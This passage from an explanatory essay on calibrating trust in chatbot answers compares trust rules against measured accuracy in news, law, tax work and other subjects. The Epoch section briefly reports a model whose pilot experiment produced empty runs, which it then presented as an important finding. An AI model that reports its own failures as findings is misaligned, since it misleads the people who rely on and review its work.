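Someone who swaps the figures for the two subjects is 80% confident on average, which matches the chatbot's overall accuracy, but scores much worse than someone who is 80% confident in every answer. Varying trust by subject therefore helps only if people know which subjects the chatbot is good at.

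The blogger rule has the worst Brier score, but in the lamp example it leads to half as much loss as the textbook rule. The Brier score penalizes too much and too little trust equally, while the harm they do depends on the stakes, so it is better for summarizing many decisions than for guiding one. If the loss from checking an answer is equally likely to be anything from zero to the loss from a mistake, each extra 0.01 on the Brier score raises the average loss per answer by 0.5% of the loss from a mistake.

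The ranking also depends on how accurate a person thinks each source is. Earlier, the tenant thought textbooks were right 97% of the time and unknown bloggers 70%. With those figures, the textbook rule scores 0.189 and the blogger rule 0.170, which reverses their order.

### News

The largest test of chatbots on the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities.

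The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives a headline figure of 45%, the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind. Problems with sources, such as missing links or links to pages that did not support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, and all four chatbots were between 18% and 22%. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that an answer is accurate is therefore about 80%, not 55%. Even that may be slightly generous, because 14% of answers lacked important context and an accurate answer can still mislead. But the journalists who judged the answers worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for readers, and may have been strict.

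Accuracy varied much more between questions than between chatbots. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar. Chatbots did worst on fast-changing stories and often presented old information as current. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Pope Francis as the current pope in an answer to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April. Copilot included the date of his death in the same answer.

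The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. Between that test and the BBC's results in the later one, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The drop in accuracy problems is small enough that it could be due to chance. The earlier test used paid versions of some chatbots and the later one used only free versions, so the comparison may understate how much the chatbots improved.

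No direct successor seems to have replaced these figures. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited them in July 2026, when the models behind them were a year old. Other tests from 2026 are smaller and measure different things. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots with questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines,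 while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got a less favorable result when it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several repeated the misinformation, both before and after the charity published its corrections. The two results need not conflict, because well-known state propaganda attracts many corrections that a chatbot can find, while a fake royal quarrel may attract only a few. Neither test shows how often chatbots are right about ordinary news, because both used questions designed to mislead.

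Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to ordinary use. For ten weeks, the charity asked leading models the same questions every day, including 22 on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the answers sometimes missed changes to policies or figures. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes a related weakness, in which chatbots get the facts right but fail on context and judgment.

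Many people trust chatbots more than these results justify. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU and BBC report, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. The test had chatbots answer questions about the news, which may be harder than summarizing a given text, but complete trust would be unjustified even if they had made half as many mistakes.

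### Law

Suppose the landlord keeps the tenant's deposit because of the stain, and the tenant asks the chatbot whether this is legal. The chatbot might state the general rule correctly but cite a court case that doesn't exist. Chatbots score very differently on tests of legal knowledge depending on whether the tests measure how well they describe rules or how accurately they cite cases.

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested four models on randomly chosen American federal court cases. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what it had decided and how it related to other cases. Error rates ranged from 58% (ChatGPT 4) to 88% (Llama 2). The models did better on newer and more prominent cases. They often accepted a false legal premise in the question, and their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

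These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and a random federal case is much more obscure than most people's legal questions. In the 2026 test of Colombian law by Manrique and colleagues, the best model got 90.5% of multiple-choice questions right, but only about half of the laws and rulings cited in a subset of the models' written answers were correct. The tests differ too much to show exactly how fast models have improved, but they suggest that the tenant should trust a chatbot's account of a general rule much more than a citation it gives from memory.

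Legal answers can also fail because laws differ from place to place and small differences in wording matter. In the EBU and BBC test, an answer from Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. An answer from Gemini stated that a change in British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the ban covered selling and supplying them. Full Fact found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A local lawyer would normally know which rules apply, but a chatbot may not have the tenant's location. He should include it in his question and check that the answer applies there.

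### Open-ended work

In professional work, a correct answer may not be good enough. Surge AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, made *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 simulated clients or firms and 1,789 files. In one example, a woman who moved out of her apartment in August 2024 asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly concluded that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit. But it did not mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exemption if the sale fell through and she took her time finding another buyer.

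This answer would have been marked right on a test that covered only her question. She would not have spotted the problem either, because it contained no false statement for her to check. Many people hire an accountant because they don't know what else to ask.

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it, so the score does not mean that 65% of the work was usable.

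The mistakes included errors of judgment that an outsider could easily miss. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

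Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Even the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks fell short, so a top benchmark score does not show that a model's work will be good enough.

A model can score high on separate criteria and still fail every task. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about 11% of the time. The tenant therefore has to decide what *p* should measure. If he asks a chatbot to write a letter contesting the loss of his deposit, he may be fairly confident in a particular sentence but should be much less confident that the whole letter is ready to send.

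Epoch is a small organization with demanding standards, so these results don't show how often AI would satisfy other employers. People who want only a rough first draft may find the same work good enough.

### The rules by subject

The results described earlier give rough accuracy figures for short facts, mathematics and medicine. About 87% of Claude Fable 5.2's definite answers to difficult factual questions were right. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called complete saturation of the test. Six models that judged how urgently patients needed care chose an acceptable level between 79% and 84% of the time.

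The next table compares these results with the confidence each rule would produce. The assumed confidence is 99.99% for a calculator, 97% for a textbook, 90% for a doctor and 70% for an unknown blogger. Outside medicine, "doctor" stands for a professional in the subject, such as a lawyer. The other three rules are to trust an answer because it links to reputable pages, because it sounds sure, or because the chatbot has just answered a few questions correctly. The assumed confidence for each of these is 95%. Confidence within five percentage points of the measured accuracy counts as about right.

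| Subject and measured figure | Calculator | Textbook | Doctor | Unknown blogger | Good links | Sounds sure | A few right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short facts, 87% | Too much | Too much | About right | Too little | Unclear | Too much (direct) | Too much |
| Mathematics, 97.6% | About right | About right | Too little | Too little | No guide | About right | Mixed (direct) |
| Medicine, 79–84% | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too little | Too much | Too much | Too much |
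| News, 80% | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too little | Too much | Too much | Too much |
| Law, multiple choice, 90.5% | Too much | Too much | About right | Too little | About right | About right | About right |
| Law, citations from memory, about 50% | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much |
| Open-ended work, no task up to standard | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much | Too much |

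Only the two entries marked "direct" rest on studies that measured both people's trust in an AI's answers and the accuracy of those answers, under conditions close to the rule. These are Steyvers and colleagues' study of explanations and Dreyfuss and Raux's study of mathematics questions. In the mathematics study, people trusted ChatGPT 3.5 too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. Both studies used models that are now old. The other 47 entries are inferred from test results and the assumed figures, and nobody has measured whether people who make these comparisons are that confident.

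Links have no verdict for two subjects, mathematics and short facts. Few people need a web page to support a calculation, so links are no guide to accuracy in mathematics. On short facts, models that search the web get between 84% and nearly all answers right, depending on the test. The whole column also rests on the assumption that people look at the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on them.

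A difference within the five-point margin can matter a lot when the stakes are high. Someone who trusts the chatbot as they would a calculator would skip a $5 check unless a mistake would cost more than $50,000. If the chatbot is 97.6% accurate, they should check whenever a mistake would cost more than about $208.

The measured figures also come from different kinds of test and different models. The news figure comes from free chatbots in mid-2025, while those for facts and mathematics come from two of the strongest models of late 2026. The gap between news and mathematics would probably shrink if both tests used the same current model. The medical figure is for complete case descriptions, and older models did much worse when members of the public had to describe the symptoms themselves.

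The Brier score can rank the four comparisons that supply a single figure. These are their scores if a person asks equally often about every subject in the table except open-ended work, for which there is no share of right answers. The calculation uses 81.5% for medicine, the middle of its range:

| Rule | All six kinds of question | Without legal citations |
|---|---|---|
| The right figure for each | 0.131 | 0.107 |
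| Doctor, 90% | 0.161 | 0.111 |
| Unknown blogger, 70% | 0.166 | 0.141 |
| Textbook, 97% | 0.179 | 0.120 |
| Calculator, 99.99% | 0.189 | 0.127 |

The doctor comparison does best in both columns, but only because the 90% accuracy assumed for doctors is close to the chatbot's average. Someone who thinks doctors are right 99% of the time would do worse with it than with the textbook comparison. The blogger comparison drops from second place to last when legal citations are left out, because it is the only one of the four that allows for many mistakes. The best rule therefore depends on both the chatbot and what a person asks about.

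Knowing the right figure for each subject helps a lot if the questions include legal citations, but otherwise hardly at all. A person could get much of the benefit from one moderate figure and a short list of exceptions, such as citations from memory, fast-moving news and work that requires judgment.

### An experiment that would compare the rules

No known study has tested the seven rules against each other. The closest experiments either assigned people a general picture of AI, as Chen and colleagues did with their videos, or tested one cue at a time, such as links or tone. To compare the rules, an experiment would need to measure both people's confidence and the accuracy of the answers in several subject areas.

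Researchers could collect a current chatbot's answers to several hundred real questions from people about facts, mathematics, health, news and law. Experts would grade the answers without knowing which ones participants would see. The researchers should keep the chatbot's natural mistakes instead of inserting their own, because how well the rules work depends partly on how many answers are wrong and how convincing the wrong ones look.

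They would then assign participants at random to nine groups. Seven would each receive one rule, such as "Treat this answer as you would a line in a textbook." An eighth would receive no rule, and a ninth would see the chatbot's measured accuracy in each subject. Everyone would judge answers from the same collection, with the links and wording unchanged. The group judging the chatbot from a few answers would first see some graded examples.

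For each answer, participants would estimate the chance that it was right, then either accept it or pay for a check, with different amounts of money at stake. Researchers could use the estimates to calculate a Brier score for every rule in every subject, and the choices to see whether the rule changed what participants did. Participants should also estimate how often textbooks, bloggers and doctors are right. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether a rule failed because the comparison was bad or because participants misjudged the source.

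The differences may be small, so the experiment would have to be fairly large. In the example at the start, 80% confidence in every answer scores 0.160 and the textbook rule scores 0.196. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 1,300 independent judgments in each group, or 33 people judging 40 answers each. But judgments by the same person tend to be similar, as do judgments of the same answer, so the real number would be higher. Comparing the rules within each subject would take several times as many people.

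### How rules go out of date

A well-chosen figure can become wrong when the chatbot changes. In November 2025, the best model on *AA-Omniscience* got about 54% of its definite answers right, so someone who gave it 70% trust, as they would an unknown blogger, would have trusted it too much. By late 2026, the best result was about 87%, so the same 70% would have been too low.

A rule about when to trust AI can also become outdated for a particular task. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. An employee who still redrew every chart would be following a rule that made sense a few models earlier.

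A rule for when to trust chatbots can also become too lenient when the chatbots change. The EBU and BBC report cites research by NewsGuard in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. They had begun to search the web, and NewsGuard thought that declining less often was one cause of an increase in false information about the news. Someone who had learned in 2024 that chatbots usually decline when they don't have the answer would have trusted them too much a year later.

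People may not notice that a rule is out of date. Someone who stopped using a chatbot after a bad experience no longer checks its answers, so they can't see that it has improved. Someone who accepts every answer may not notice that the chatbot has become worse, or that they have started asking about a subject where it was never good.

Consider a user who doubted almost every chatbot answer in 2023 and 2024 unless they knew enough to verify it. In 2025, they noticed fewer mistakes and began to use chatbots for real work. They now check sources much less, even on subjects they know little about, unless an answer seems wrong. When more is at stake, they ask several chatbots instead of looking for independent evidence. They compare their growing trust in chatbots to the way people gradually came to trust Wikipedia.

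Falling error rates justify some of this change. If a check costs $5 and a chatbot's accuracy rises from 54% to 87%, the user can stop checking answers where a mistake would cost between about $11 and $38, but checking is still worthwhile when a mistake would cost more. In 2025, the change was reasonable for everyday questions and for published facts that the chatbot looked up. It was premature for fast-moving news and for obscure facts recalled from memory, which leading models still got wrong almost half the time when they answered.

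People are less reliable at sensing that an answer is wrong when the subject is unfamiliar, and they also notice the fewest mistakes there. They would have a better reason to check less if published results for the subject, or a record of their own spot checks, showed that the AI's answers were accurate.

Asking several chatbots helps, but the user relies on it in the cases where it is least adequate. When two chatbots that are each right 80% of the time agree, there is a roughly 90% chance that they are right. That is enough for the $20 tray, where the threshold is 75%, but not for the $100 worktop.
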